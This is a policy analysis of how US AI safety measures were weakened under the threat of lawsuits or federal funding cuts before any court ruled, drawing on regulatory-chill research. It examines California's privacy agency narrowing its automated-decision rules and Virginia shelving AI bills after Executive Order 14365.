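# Anticipatory retreat: AI safety measures weakened under legal or political threat before any ruling

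## What anticipatory retreat is and how to recognise it

Anticipatory retreat occurs when people weaken, delay or abandon a measure that they expect would bring a lawsuit, a funding cut or political punishment, although no ruling requires them to change it. Legislatures, regulators, standards bodies and companies with published policies all do it. The behaviour is older than artificial intelligence. Governments have held back rules on mining and cigarettes because companies threatened to take them to arbitration. In 2025 and 2026, legislatures, agencies and companies softened or shelved several AI safety measures, some of them under open threat. "Safety measures" here include rules on catastrophic risk, discrimination by automated systems, and chatbots.

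The right response to a weakened measure depends on whether the threat caused the change. If legislators weakened a bill because they came to think it was a bad one, there is nothing to fix. If they feared a lawsuit they would probably have won, a better estimate of their chances or money for lawyers might have kept the bill intact.

Several other behaviours can look like anticipatory retreat from outside. A state that stops enforcing a law after a judge has blocked it is obeying a ruling rather than anticipating one. A civil servant who shelves a report on a minister's instructions is following an order, so any retreat was the minister's, and the minister's reasons are the ones to examine. A legislator who narrows a bill because she finds the objections to it correct has changed her mind on the merits. This can happen in the same week as a threat, or even because of one, since a letter threatening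 a lawsuit may also contain sound criticism of the drafting.

Anticipatory retreat is hardest to distinguish from a response to ordinary lobbying. A lobbyist typically describes what the measure itself would bring about, such as higher costs or lost jobs. A threat adds something the measure would not cause on its own, such as a lawsuit or the loss of an unrelated grant. A company's warning that it will leave could be either. *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions* (Milsom, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a review of 89 sources on how investment rules affect policy on non-communicable diseases (NCDs), includes such a case from Fiji. When the government suggested regulating the food supply, food companies threatened to move their investments elsewhere, and the government reportedly dropped the idea. A company's departure is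 an effect of the rule if the rule has made its business unprofitable, but a punishment if the company leaves to make an example of the country. The company may word its warning the same way in both cases, so without evidence that it means to punish, it seems fairer to count the warning as lobbying.

Anticipatory retreat is not wrong by definition. Some measures are unlawful or badly made, and an authority that drops one early avoids a trial.

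### Three kinds of chill

Most research on this behaviour concerns investment treaties. More than 3,000 of them allow a foreign company to bring a claim against a government before a panel of arbitrators, usually three, and seek compensation for a policy that harmed its investment. Researchers suspect that governments hold back from regulating because they fear a dispute, and call this regulatory chill. Tienhaara (2017), in *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World*, counts a measure as chilled if the government fails to enact or enforce it, or alters it so much that little of the original purpose survives. She points out that the tribunals can only award money, though many people think they can force a government to repeal a rule. Every rollback under treaty pressure is therefore, at least formally, the government's own choice. American courts can block a statute, so the American AI cases require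 more care to establish whether the court or the legislature acted first.

Schram, Friel and colleagues (2018), in *Internalisation of International Investment Agreements in Public Policymaking*, treat chill as one possible response among others once officials have started to take treaties into account. Officials can weigh the risk of a dispute and go ahead anyway. Later researchers have drawn on this work for a division of chill into three kinds, according to what sets the government off:

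- Anticipatory chill comes from fear of disputes in general, with no particular opponent in view. Canadian ministries, for example, began to have government lawyers vet new proposals for trade and investment risk.
- Response chill follows a specific threat or dispute. In 2002 Indonesia exempted 13 companies from a ban on open-pit mining in protected forests after they threatened arbitration.
- Precedential chill follows the end of a dispute over a similar measure. After Canada settled a claim by the Ethyl Corporation, an American company, over a ban on a petrol additive, Canadian officials described a widespread reluctance to make policy that might trigger another claim.

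Anticipatory retreat covers all three, despite the overlap in names, because in each the government acts before anyone has ruled on its own measure. It is also broader than chill because it includes companies as well as governments, and fear of political punishment as well as fear of litigation.

Tienhaara uses a slightly different scheme. Her "internalization chill" and "threat chill" correspond to anticipatory and response chill. She adds "cross-border chill", in which a company sues one government and others wait to see what happens, as New Zealand did with its tobacco packaging law while a claim against Australia was pending. The company need not expect to win, because delay in all its other markets can cover the cost of a years-long case in one small market. In the threefold division above, this is response chill while the case is open, and a government that backs away after it closes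 shows precedential chill.

The often-cited Ethyl settlement shows how easily these labels can be misapplied. Canada paid the company 20 million Canadian dollars and repealed the ban. But Milsom and colleagues note in their review that several provinces had already successfully challenged the ban under domestic procedures, and some observers think this defeat was the main reason for the repeal. If they are right, Canada was largely complying with a ruling. The reluctance that officials described afterwards is better evidence of chill than the repeal is.

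### Four tests

Four tests help to tell a retreat from its look-alikes:

1. The threat came before the change, and no ruling intervened.
2. The text became weaker, or its start date moved back, or it disappeared.
3. The decision-makers cited the threat.
4. No rival explanation fits better.

Dates and successive drafts usually settle the first two. The main complication is what counts as a ruling, because American courts issue orders well before they decide a case. A preliminary injunction is an order that blocks a law while the lawsuit over it proceeds. A judge grants one if the challenger is likely to win and meets further conditions, such as showing that it would otherwise suffer lasting harm. The injunction is provisional but binding, so a state that stops enforcing its law because of one has not retreated. A stipulated order is an agreement between the two sides that a judge signs without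 deciding who is right. A state that promises in such an order not to enforce its law has retreated before a ruling.

Comparing drafts is also harder when a delay may make the measure legally stronger. In South Africa, health officials took longer over a nutrition label for food packages because they wanted evidence that would stand up in a trade dispute. This fits the definition because an expected challenge caused the delay, but the eventual label may be harder to overturn than a quick one would have been.

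Timing and text together still prove little about cause. The label comes from *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill in public health* (Milsom, Smith and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of South African nutrition and alcohol policy, which also includes a case that shows the problem. South Africa proposed a 20% tax on sugary drinks. A sugar-producing European country objected that the tax would breach South Africa's trade commitments, and the tax came in at 11%. The interviews leave open why the rate fell. The lower rate looks like a retreat, but a health official who knew the process said that health had in the end overridden trade.

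Public statements of motive can hide an anticipatory retreat or falsely suggest one. Tienhaara observes that officials are reluctant to admit that they abandoned a sound measure out of fear, especially if their government is still signing the treaties that expose it to claims. Admitting it would show future opponents that threats work. A threat can also be a convenient excuse. According to Milsom and colleagues' review, some Australian parties that opposed a tobacco packaging law cited its legal risk as a reason not to regulate. Whether someone mentions a threat therefore doesn't settle whether it caused the decision. A memo written before the decision is better evidence than a press statement made afterwards, and a remark that embarrasses the speaker is better evidence than one that flatters them.

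Confidential interviews help somewhat. One South African trade official openly told Milsom and colleagues that the government had held back a tobacco measure while cases against Australia were under way because it did not want to adopt a rule it might later have to reverse. But the researchers, who interviewed 36 people, found it very difficult to recruit government figures in the more political roles. Some health officials acknowledged that pressure from trading partners might pass between senior politicians in closed settings, where neither the officials nor the researchers would see it.

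It is difficult to rule out other explanations for a retreat because threats are seldom the only pressure on a government. Rao found in a set of case studies on regulatory chill that large corporations often combine arbitration with lobbying, domestic lawsuits and diplomacy. One tactic can also strengthen another. Tienhaara describes an advertising campaign in which the Australian tobacco industry told taxpayers that a new law would waste their money on litigation, when the industry itself was the likely litigant. A government that gives way under this combined pressure may not know how much each tactic contributed.

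A measure that nobody proposed is hard to find because it leaves no draft to compare and no decision to explain. A researcher would need to know which rules would have existed without the fear of legal or political action. Tienhaara discusses two Canadian studies that show how much the answer depends on who is interviewed. Côté interviewed federal regulators in health, safety and the environment, found that few of them knew much about investment disputes, and concluded that the potential for chill was low. Van Harten and Scott interviewed provincial officials and found that ministries had changed their decision-making to allow for such disputes, with government lawyers playing a key part. Both findings can be true, because if lawyers remove the risky proposals, ordinary regulators never have to think about a lawsuit and can truthfully say so. Any list of known retreats will therefore lean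 towards measures that got far enough to leave written records.

If a change passes the tests on timing and text but nobody cited the threat, anticipatory retreat is no more than possible. It becomes probable when decision-makers cited the threat in a setting where they had little to gain from saying so, and no other explanation fits the change as well.

### A simple decision model

A small piece of arithmetic shows why a sensible authority might give way even to a threat that it considers legally weak. Let the full measure be worth B to the people who decide, and let a weakened version that nobody would challenge be worth b. An opponent challenges the full measure with probability c. Defence then costs D, and the measure falls with probability q, in which case it is worth nothing. Separately, with probability f, someone imposes a punishment F, for instance by cutting off a grant. The measure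 survives with probability 1 − cq, so the authority should keep it if

(1 − cq)B − cD − fF > b.

In a hypothetical case, B = 100, b = 40, c = 0.9, q = 0.3 and D = 10. A challenge is 90% likely, and the challenger has a 30% chance of winning. Without any punishment, the full measure is worth 0.73 × 100 − 9 = 64. That is more than 40, so the authority keeps it and defends it in court if challenged. A one-in-ten chance of a punishment of 500 adds an expected loss of 50. This reduces the full measure's value to 14, so the authority chooses the weakened version instead.

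| What the authority expects | Value of the full measure | Value of the weakened version | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A likely lawsuit only | 64 | 40 | Keep |
| A possible punishment only | 50 | 40 | Keep |
| Both | 14 | 40 | Drop |

The retreat happens only when both threats, the lawsuit and the punishment, are present. This makes the test on rival explanations hard to apply, because an observer can't name one threat as the cause and rule out the other.

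The model leaves out an authority's option to pass the weakened version after losing in court, which adds cq × b, or 10.8, to the value of trying. With the punishment included, the total is 24.8, still well below 40. The model also doesn't account for the possibility that officials dread a large loss more than its expected value warrants, which would make them retreat sooner. And D is large for some authorities. In the literature that Milsom and colleagues reviewed, the average cost of defending an investment claim is commonly given as more than US$8 million, which would strain many health ministries even if they were sure to win.

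Janeba (2016), in *Regulatory Chill and the Effect of Investor State Dispute Settlements*, reaches a similar result with a fuller model, in which the company also decides whether to sue. The company and the government both know whether the law entitles the company to compensation, but the court may get it wrong. If the court is of middling quality and litigation is cheap, a company with no valid claim sues anyway, and a government that foresees this may choose not to regulate. However, Janeba cautions that the government regulates too little only from its own country's point of view. Once the company's lost profits are also counted, the model never produces too little regulation and sometimes produces too much. The B in the inequality above has the same limitation, because it is what the measure is worth to those who decide, and they may be wrong about its worth to everyone else.

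For American AI laws, estimates of q often depend on two legal arguments, preemption and compelled speech. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. It is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied when federal rules leave no room for state law or conflict with it (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023, *Federal Preemption*). A president cannot preempt state law by executive order. Preemption generally requires an act of Congress, or a regulation from an agency to which Congress has given the necessary authority (Bullock 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). *AI Executive Order Presentation* (Sehgal 2026) makes the same distinction between orders and regulations for Vermont's legislators. Compelled speech is speech that the government requires, such as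 a mandatory disclosure. US courts test it against the First Amendment, and opponents can raise this argument against the many AI laws that require companies to disclose something.

The model's first lesson is that a weak legal case can work when tied to a large punishment. In the example, the authority gives way to the lawsuit alone only if q exceeds about 0.56, but a q of 0.02 is enough once the punishment is added. The US executive order of December 2025 combines the two kinds of threat by directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and to withhold some funding. Bullock doubts that the main legal arguments against the best-known state laws would succeed, but expects that the prospect of losing broadband grants, or waiting years for them, could discourage some states even if they could eventually win the money in court. The same threat will not move every state, because a rich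 state can do without a grant that a poor rural state depends on. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026), states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president had warned them not to.

Investment disputes offer some evidence that firms can gain from filing weak cases. Pelc, in *What Explains the Low Success Rate of Investor-State Disputes?*, examined 742 disputes and found that most now concern regulation that lowers an investment's value without seizing it. Investors win fewer than one in ten claims of this type against democracies. Pelc suggests that some firms can gain from filing even if they lose, because the case frightens other regulators. These firms would be willing to file weaker cases, so they should lose more often, and they would have less reason to settle early. The data show both patterns. This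 doesn't establish motive, since the success rate would also fall if tribunals had grown more sympathetic to regulators. But it does weaken the argument, often made by policy-makers, that investors' poor record proves the system poses little threat.

The second lesson is that retreat prevents the ruling that would have corrected an exaggerated q. In the example without the punishment, if the true chance of losing in court is 0.1 but the authority believes it is 0.6, it values the full measure at 37 and the weakened version at 40, so it backs down. The full measure was actually worth 82. Because no court hears the case, the authority never learns of its mistake, and the next authority to face the same threat has no decision to consult. Tienhaara points out that vague treaty terms and the absence of binding precedent can distort governments' view of their chances, and that officials who know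 little investment law are the least likely to notice a bluff.

A decided case does change behaviour. South African trade officials told Milsom and colleagues that Australia's victory had greatly raised their government's confidence in its own tobacco proposal, even though investment tribunals do not have to follow one another's decisions. A company that takes its argument to a tribunal risks having it dismissed, and Milsom and colleagues note in their review that a dismissal would weaken the argument in later lobbying. A company that doubts its case may therefore do better to keep threatening a claim without filing it.

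## California's privacy agency narrows its rules on automated decisions after warnings of lawsuits

The California Privacy Protection Agency is a state regulator with a five-member board, the only one of its kind in the United States. Voters created it in 2020 through Proposition 24, which extended a 2018 privacy statute. The amended law requires the agency to write rules on "automated decisionmaking technology", including people's rights to learn how businesses use it and to opt out. The law does not define the term, so the agency had to decide how many systems to cover. Its first draft covered a great many, and in 2025 the agency narrowed it sharply. The rules concern decisions that software makes about individuals, such as in hiring or lending, and have little to do with catastrophic risk.

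This case is easier to examine than most because the board has to deliberate in public. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) published a transcript of the board's 4 April 2025 meeting, where the main cuts began and members argued at length about whether fear of lawsuits should influence their decisions.

### What the first draft required

The agency opened its draft for comment in November 2024. The draft covered systems that process personal information and either replace a human decision or "substantially facilitate" one. A business took on duties if it used such a system for a significant decision about someone, such as whether they got a job, a loan or a home. It also took on duties if it profiled people extensively, which included monitoring workers and students and tracking people in public places. Profiling for behavioural advertising, which targets people based on their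 online activity, also counted, even when a company advertised to its own customers. The draft also covered using personal information to train systems capable of certain uses, such as facial recognition.

In each case the business would have had to assess the privacy risks and tell people beforehand, and let them opt out. The same package included annual cybersecurity audits, which the statute requires and which made up most of the cost.

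The agency received 1,664 pages of written comments. Most submissions favoured the draft, because about 430 of them came from a consumer letter-writing campaign. About 165 others came from industry groups and similar organisations, and 13 from civil society groups.

### The cuts, from April to July

Four of the five board members attended the meeting on 4 April. The agency's lawyers presented options drawn from the comments, and the board gave instructions for a new draft.

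| | Draft of November 2024 | Board's directions of 4 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that replace or substantially facilitate a human decision | Only those without a qualified human reviewer |
| Behavioural advertising | Notice, opt-out and risk assessment | No separate duties |
| Training | Any system capable of a listed use | Only if the business uses the system that way, plans to, or lets others do so |
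| Significant decisions | Included insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services | Excluded all three |
| Annual report to the agency | A summary of each risk assessment | Mainly a count of assessments and a signed certification |

The change in the first row probably matters most. Under the new definition, software that ranks job applicants falls outside the rules if a person who knows how to interpret the ranking makes the decision. How much protection remains depends on how seriously that person reviews the output. Industry preferred an option that would have covered only fully automated decisions. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, argued against it with the example of a health insurer where one doctor had decided 60,000 claims in a month by ticking a box. Swati Chintala of the advocacy group TechEquity used a similar example against the option the board chose, warning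 that a business could present a cursory check as human involvement.

Press accounts differ on whether the California Privacy Protection Agency's board eliminated the requirements on training. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) reported that it had, but the agency's transcript shows that on 4 April the board only narrowed them.

On 1 May the board approved a revised text for a second round of comments. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this version dropped the term "artificial intelligence". It also no longer required businesses to explain how they ensured the quality of the personal information their systems processed, only to identify and document that information. Urban praised the staff's work but said they had moved the rules further towards business than the board's April guidance called for. "We've really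 cut to the bone" of what the statute requires, she said.

Staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses initially covered would no longer have to comply, according to a CalMatters story republished in Carrier Management, an insurance trade outlet. These figures appear to cover only part of the package, probably the rules on automated decisions, because the agency's earlier estimate for the whole package was about $3.5 billion. IAPP reported that direct costs fell 64%, to "USD1.24 million", but "million" must be a slip for "billion", since a 64% cut from $3.5 billion leaves about $1.26 billion.

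The board adopted the rules unanimously on 24 July. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025) reported that the agency had made no further significant changes after the second comment period and that industry groups and California residents objected.

### The argument inside the board

Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped to write Proposition 24, opened the April debate by saying that the agency was "on notice" that it would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties". He listed six lines of attack he had found in the comments:

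- The cybersecurity rules told businesses how to carry out an audit, when the statute let the agency define only its scope.
- The risk assessments were compelled speech.
- The statute nowhere mentioned "behavioral advertising" in the sense the draft used.
- The rules would destroy companies' advertising to their own customers, which he believed a Supreme Court decision protected.
- The notices that businesses had to give before using a system were also compelled speech.
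- The statute said so little about automated decisions that such extensive rules would amount to an unconstitutional delegation of power.

Mactaggart thought many of these arguments credible, but he spoke as much about the burden of defending the rules as about the chance of losing. He said litigation would take years and drain a young agency's resources. He also feared a political backlash, calling the draft "a complete gift to those seeking federal preemption of our entire bill". He moved to have staff report on the legal risks and to pause work on the rules in the meantime.

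The threat was believable. Another member, Jeffrey Worthe, mentioned that the California Chamber of Commerce was already suing the agency. Mactaggart also said that "the ADC" had lost in court for being too prescriptive, apparently referring to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a children's online privacy law.

Urban replied that the agency's lawyers had considered these risks from the start, and that the board's job was to make policy. Later in the meeting, Laird, the agency's general counsel, asked whether members wanted the options with the least litigation risk, whatever the policy result. Urban said no, explaining that "any litigation risk is not the standard that I'm worried about". She added that the discussion was "inviting litigation" because it encouraged companies to sue whether or not their claims had merit.

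Urban's position challenges the simple decision model's assumption that nobody will contest the weakened version. If companies will bring weak claims anyway, retreating protects the agency less than it seems to, and showing fear publicly may attract more claims. Urban also pointed out that the statute required the agency to regulate automated decisions, so dropping the rules entirely, as Worthe had suggested, would create a new legal risk. But her argument works better against abandoning the rules than against narrowing them, because narrower rules give fewer companies a reason to sue and leave fewer provisions to challenge.

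Urban may also have been more willing to bargain than her statement about litigation risk suggests. When Drew Liebert, another member, asked Mactaggart whether the staff's options would meet his concerns, Urban asked what removing behavioural advertising would do. She was raising the possibility of a major cut in response to a speech that was largely about being sued, but Mactaggart's concerns also included cost and the limits of the statute, so her question does not show that she feared a suit. When the board took up that item in the afternoon, staff recommended the cut to simplify implementation, and Urban insisted that the agency had the authority to keep the provision.

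Mactaggart's motion never came to a vote. Liebert worried that a public report would give opponents a "blueprint", and Urban refused to support one. Staff instead agreed to give members confidential legal advice on the revised text. The public cannot see this advice, which would be the best evidence of whether legal risk led to the further cuts that appeared in May.

### What else could explain the cuts

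Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board in April, arguing that the rules could impose substantial costs and that the agency could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* made the letter public about three weeks after the April meeting, so the letter cannot explain the first cuts. But Newsom also wrote that his office had raised the same concerns with agency staff over the previous year. The letter arrived before the May meeting, while staff were cutting more than the board had asked. The letter and the confidential legal advice are both plausible causes of those extra cuts, and the timing does not show whether one or both contributed.

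The passages KQED quoted contain no threat, but the agency had reasons to stay on good terms with the governor and legislators. At the May meeting, members discussed bills that would give the agency new work, and staff advised supporting one on the security of high-risk AI systems only if legislators added enforcement powers for the agency. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript, *Board Meeting* (2025), Liebert said he hoped the agency's efforts to "strike that balance" would show the legislature and the governor's office that it was the natural place for such work. He was speaking about pending bills in general, so the remark is only indirect evidence about these rules. But it suggests that some members hoped to gain something from moderation, a different motive from fear of lawsuits.

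Legislators also complained that the agency was usurping their authority while they were considering many AI bills themselves. This complaint seems to best explain why the agency removed "artificial intelligence" from the text, since IAPP reported that board members had agreed to drop the term to leave the legislature room for a comprehensive law. Worthe said in April that voters in 2020 could hardly have meant the agency to regulate AI, when most people knew nothing about it.

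Business groups argued mainly about cost and scope. A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce compared the first-year bill of $3.5 billion to "a massive tax increase", and Worthe said he was not comfortable passing rules without knowing what they would cost individual firms. These claims concern the rules' effects, so they count as ordinary lobbying. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told CalMatters that each draft had been weaker than the last and that this tracked pressure from industry. She may well be right, but the pattern doesn't show whether the board feared a lawsuit or had accepted the economic case, because industry made both legal and economic arguments in its comments.

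Mactaggart had also opposed the draft on its merits for more than a year. He told the board that he agreed with many of the critics, that the rules went far beyond the statute, and that the agency was regulating AI "through the back door of privacy". He would presumably have wanted most of the same cuts without any threat of a lawsuit, which makes his warning weaker evidence of motive.

CalMatters reported that the agency had also recently lost Vinhcent Le, the board member who led the drafting, and Ashkan Soltani, its executive director, both of whom observers regarded as pro-consumer. Soltani's successor, Tom Kemp, had been in the job for two days when the board met in April. A board with different members might have kept more of the draft despite the same threats.

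### Applying the four tests

The case passes the test on timing because no court had ruled on the draft when the board made its cuts in April and May. Mactaggart found the legal objections in comments that the agency had received by February. If he did mean the children's privacy law, his remark suggests some precedential chill, but a ruling on that law did not oblige the agency to change this draft. The staff's estimates show that the cuts also made the text much weaker.

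The evidence on the third test is mixed. Mactaggart openly cited the threat of lawsuits, and Worthe said that once the board had revised the text, it would be "foolish" not to look at the legal risk. Urban rejected legal risk as a standard. Mactaggart had something to gain from stressing the danger, as Urban did from denying it.

The case for anticipatory retreat is weakest on the fourth test. Cost, pressure from the governor and legislators, turnover at the agency and sincere doubts about its mandate could together explain most of the cuts. Anticipatory retreat is therefore possible, and the threat of lawsuits probably helped board members who already wanted narrower rules. But the evidence does not support the claim that the board would have kept its original draft without that threat.

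It is unclear whether anyone has sued over the final rules. Businesses have until 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, so potential challengers may have seen little reason to hurry. A lawsuit against the narrower text would support Urban's view that companies sue regardless. If none comes, Mactaggart could say that the cuts prevented one, but the companies may never have intended to sue.

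## Virginia, Utah and Florida: AI bills shelved after a federal threat

California's privacy agency worried mainly about lawsuits from companies, but state legislators also faced a federal threat after President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Under the order, states that regulate AI risk lawsuits and funding cuts. In the sessions that followed, lawmakers in Virginia, Utah and Florida shelved AI bills that the order or the White House had put in doubt. Most of the bills concerned chatbots, children and consumer protection. Utah's also covered frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

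### What the order directs

Trump's stated aim is one "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 state ones. Until Congress passes such a standard, the order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies four main tasks:

- The Attorney General sets up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful in some other way.
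- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws. The list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws whose disclosure rules may breach the First Amendment.
- The department makes states with listed laws ineligible for part of a broadband grant programme, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies decide whether they can attach similar conditions to their own discretionary grants. A state might have to refrain from passing a conflicting AI law, or sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant runs.

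The order also requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter their outputs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

In 2021 Congress put about $42 billion into the grant programme, called Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD), to bring internet connections to places without them. The order threatens only the programme's "non-deployment" funds, which are what a state has left once it has paid for those connections. States hope to spend this money on things like mobile coverage and digital literacy. About $21 billion was left unspent because the Trump administration told states in 2025 to favour the cheapest technology.

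The order tells White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress, which may not propose preempting state laws on certain subjects, including child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the draft legislation. Nothing in the order stops the Commerce Department from listing a child safety law, or the task force from suing over one. Levy (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* that the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. The order contains no such promise.

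Like any executive order, this one cannot preempt state law, and it gives the Justice Department no new right to sue. *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, explains that the department must base each case on a federal statute or the Constitution. Courts will also give federal agencies' readings of the law less weight than they once did, because the Supreme Court has ended the practice of deferring to them. And the administration cannot change funding terms that Congress set. The Brennan Center concluded that the order was "little more than political theater". That seems right about the order's legal force, but the prospect of waiting years for a grant could still deter some states, as Bullock expected.

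### What agencies had done by late 2026

Federal agencies carried out little of the order on time.

| Task | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | Established by a memo of 9 January |
| List of "onerous" laws | 11 March | Missed; apparently still unpublished in late 2026 |
| Condition on broadband money | 11 March | Missed; guidance on the leftover money still missing on 30 September |
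| FTC statement | 11 March | Missed; promised "very soon" in April |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the list | Not due until the list appears |
| Proposal to Congress | No date | Four pages, published in March |

S&P Global (2026) reported the Justice Department's January memo. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported the missed deadlines and described them as raising doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through. The missing list may have made the threat less credible, but it also left states uncertain, because legislators had no listed laws to compare with their bills.

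The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, kept postponing a decision. Its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on 30 June that there was "no final decision" on linking the money to AI laws (Roll Call 2026, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*). In September the agency announced another round of construction grants but left other uses of the money to later guidance (Roll Call 2026, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*). The next day it said this guidance would not come right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). By the end of the month, senators from both parties were pressing for the guidance (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). States were therefore waiting for the money whether or not they had regulated AI.

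Levy found no sign that, as of mid-June, the White House had enforced the order by suing a state or withholding money. The closest it had come was the Justice Department's intervention in a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law.

The administration did use BEAD against state internet regulations. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen 2026) reported in October that California had until 1 November to accept a $1.42 billion grant, on terms that would stop it enforcing those regulations for 14 years. California took the money but disputed the conditions, saying that it still wanted to enforce rules such as net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). So legislators who feared for their broadband grants had some reason to, even though the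 condition on AI laws had not yet appeared.

Congress could preempt state AI laws, but by September 2026 it had not agreed on how. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them (*Who Governs the Machine?* 2026). In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill. In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Leading members of both parties attacked their draft, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, co-sponsored a bill that would instead repeal the order.

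By September, dozens of AI bills were pending in both chambers of Congress (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development, but expected that regulation might take a while.

### Virginia

Virginia is the clearest case because the legislator who held up the bills explained why. Cliff Hayes, a Democrat who chairs the technology committee of the state's House of Delegates, set three conditions for AI bills, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). A bill could not conflict with the state's consumer data law, cost the state a significant amount, or clash with Trump's order.

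Democrats, who hold the majority, tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*, partly because they worried about the broadband money. These are the ones most clearly linked to the order:

| Bill | Sponsor | What it would have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 635 | Michelle Maldonado, Democrat | Restricted chatbots that act as companions, after cases of self-harm and suicide | Postponed to 2027 for study |
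| SB 796 | Tara Durant, Republican | Set similar limits for minors only | Postponed to 2027 for study |
| SB 586 | Saddam Salim, Democrat | Made health insurers show how they use AI on claims, and barred them from relying on it alone | Postponed to 2027 for study |
| Ticket bill | Hayes | Limited the use of AI bots to buy up concert tickets | Withdrawn by Hayes |
| Certification bill | Hayes | Created a way to certify trusted AI providers | Turned into a study |

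Bills on AI in therapy and police use of AI also failed, as did one requiring reports on AI's effect on state employees. A data protection bill, SB 85, passed the Senate but died in the House. The reasons for these failures are less clear, although VPM News found that sponsors of rejected AI bills mainly cited the order and the broadband money.

Measures that required little of companies did better. Cardinal News (2026) reported that the legislature unanimously approved an AI safety advisory board, programmes against AI fraud and a study of AI policies at the state's colleges. The legislature also passed a bill by the Democrat Sam Rasoul asking the education department to collect data on AI and write guidance for schools. Rasoul said the bill fell far short of the mandate he wanted, and told Radio IQ, in *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026), that "our goal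 with this bill is not to encroach on the EO". The order may have influenced the bill's wording.

Hayes gave three different figures for the money at risk: $300 million in WHRO's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), more than $800 million at a hearing on 23 February, and $1.48 billion to Radio IQ after the session. The largest figure is Virginia's entire BEAD allocation, which VPM News put at close to $1.5 billion, but the order threatened only the leftover part. For that part, $800 million is plausible, because it is a little over half of Virginia's allocation and about half of the programme's money was left over nationally. The $300 million figure matches neither amount and may have been a provisional estimate.

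Even at the middle figure of $800 million, a 5% chance of losing the money is an expected loss of $40 million. That is a lot to risk for a bill that its sponsor can bring back next year.

Hayes gave up two of his own bills, which supports his public explanation. The explanation alone would be weak evidence, since a Democrat loses little by blaming Trump. He told WHRO that he asked for his ticket bill to be struck because it had been flagged by a group reviewing AI bills for their risk to the funding, which included the office of Governor Abigail Spanberger. Spanberger's spokesperson told VPM News that the office was working with sponsors to account for federal actions that put the broadband money at risk. Maldonado, who wanted her bill to pass, blamed the "chilling effect" of the order.

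Virginia officials also had other reasons to wait. Hayes told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, and that it was not always best for a state to be first. Spanberger wanted Virginia to be the top state for business, which could have made her office wary of new rules even without the federal threat. Salim's view seems to have hardened. Just after the committee postponed his insurance bill, he called the concerns about funding "real". In a later interview with Cardinal News, he said legislators were moving too slowly and using the order as a "smoke screen". He doubted that the bills would have affected the funding, and thought the state could have sued if they had.

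Virginia's Senate passed a bill on children's use of chatbots despite the same threat. Bill Stanley, a Republican who voted for Durant's bill, told WHRO that he wasn't worried about funding cuts. The outcome therefore depended heavily on one House committee and its chair.

The committee shelved bills in February, before the Commerce Department's list was due, so nobody could know which laws would count as onerous. Maldonado at first thought her bill was likely safe because the order listed child safety among its exceptions. She became less sure after the White House opposed a Utah bill that also dealt with child safety.

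Hayes's own bills and Salim's insurance bill, which Hayes said might affect the federal funds, are probably cases of anticipatory retreat. Doubts about the drafting might have been enough to delay several of the others. As of the end of September, Virginia had given up a year of possible chatbot rules and still did not know whether it would receive the leftover money. Hayes could not have known that in February, but it favours Salim's side of the argument.

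### Utah and Florida

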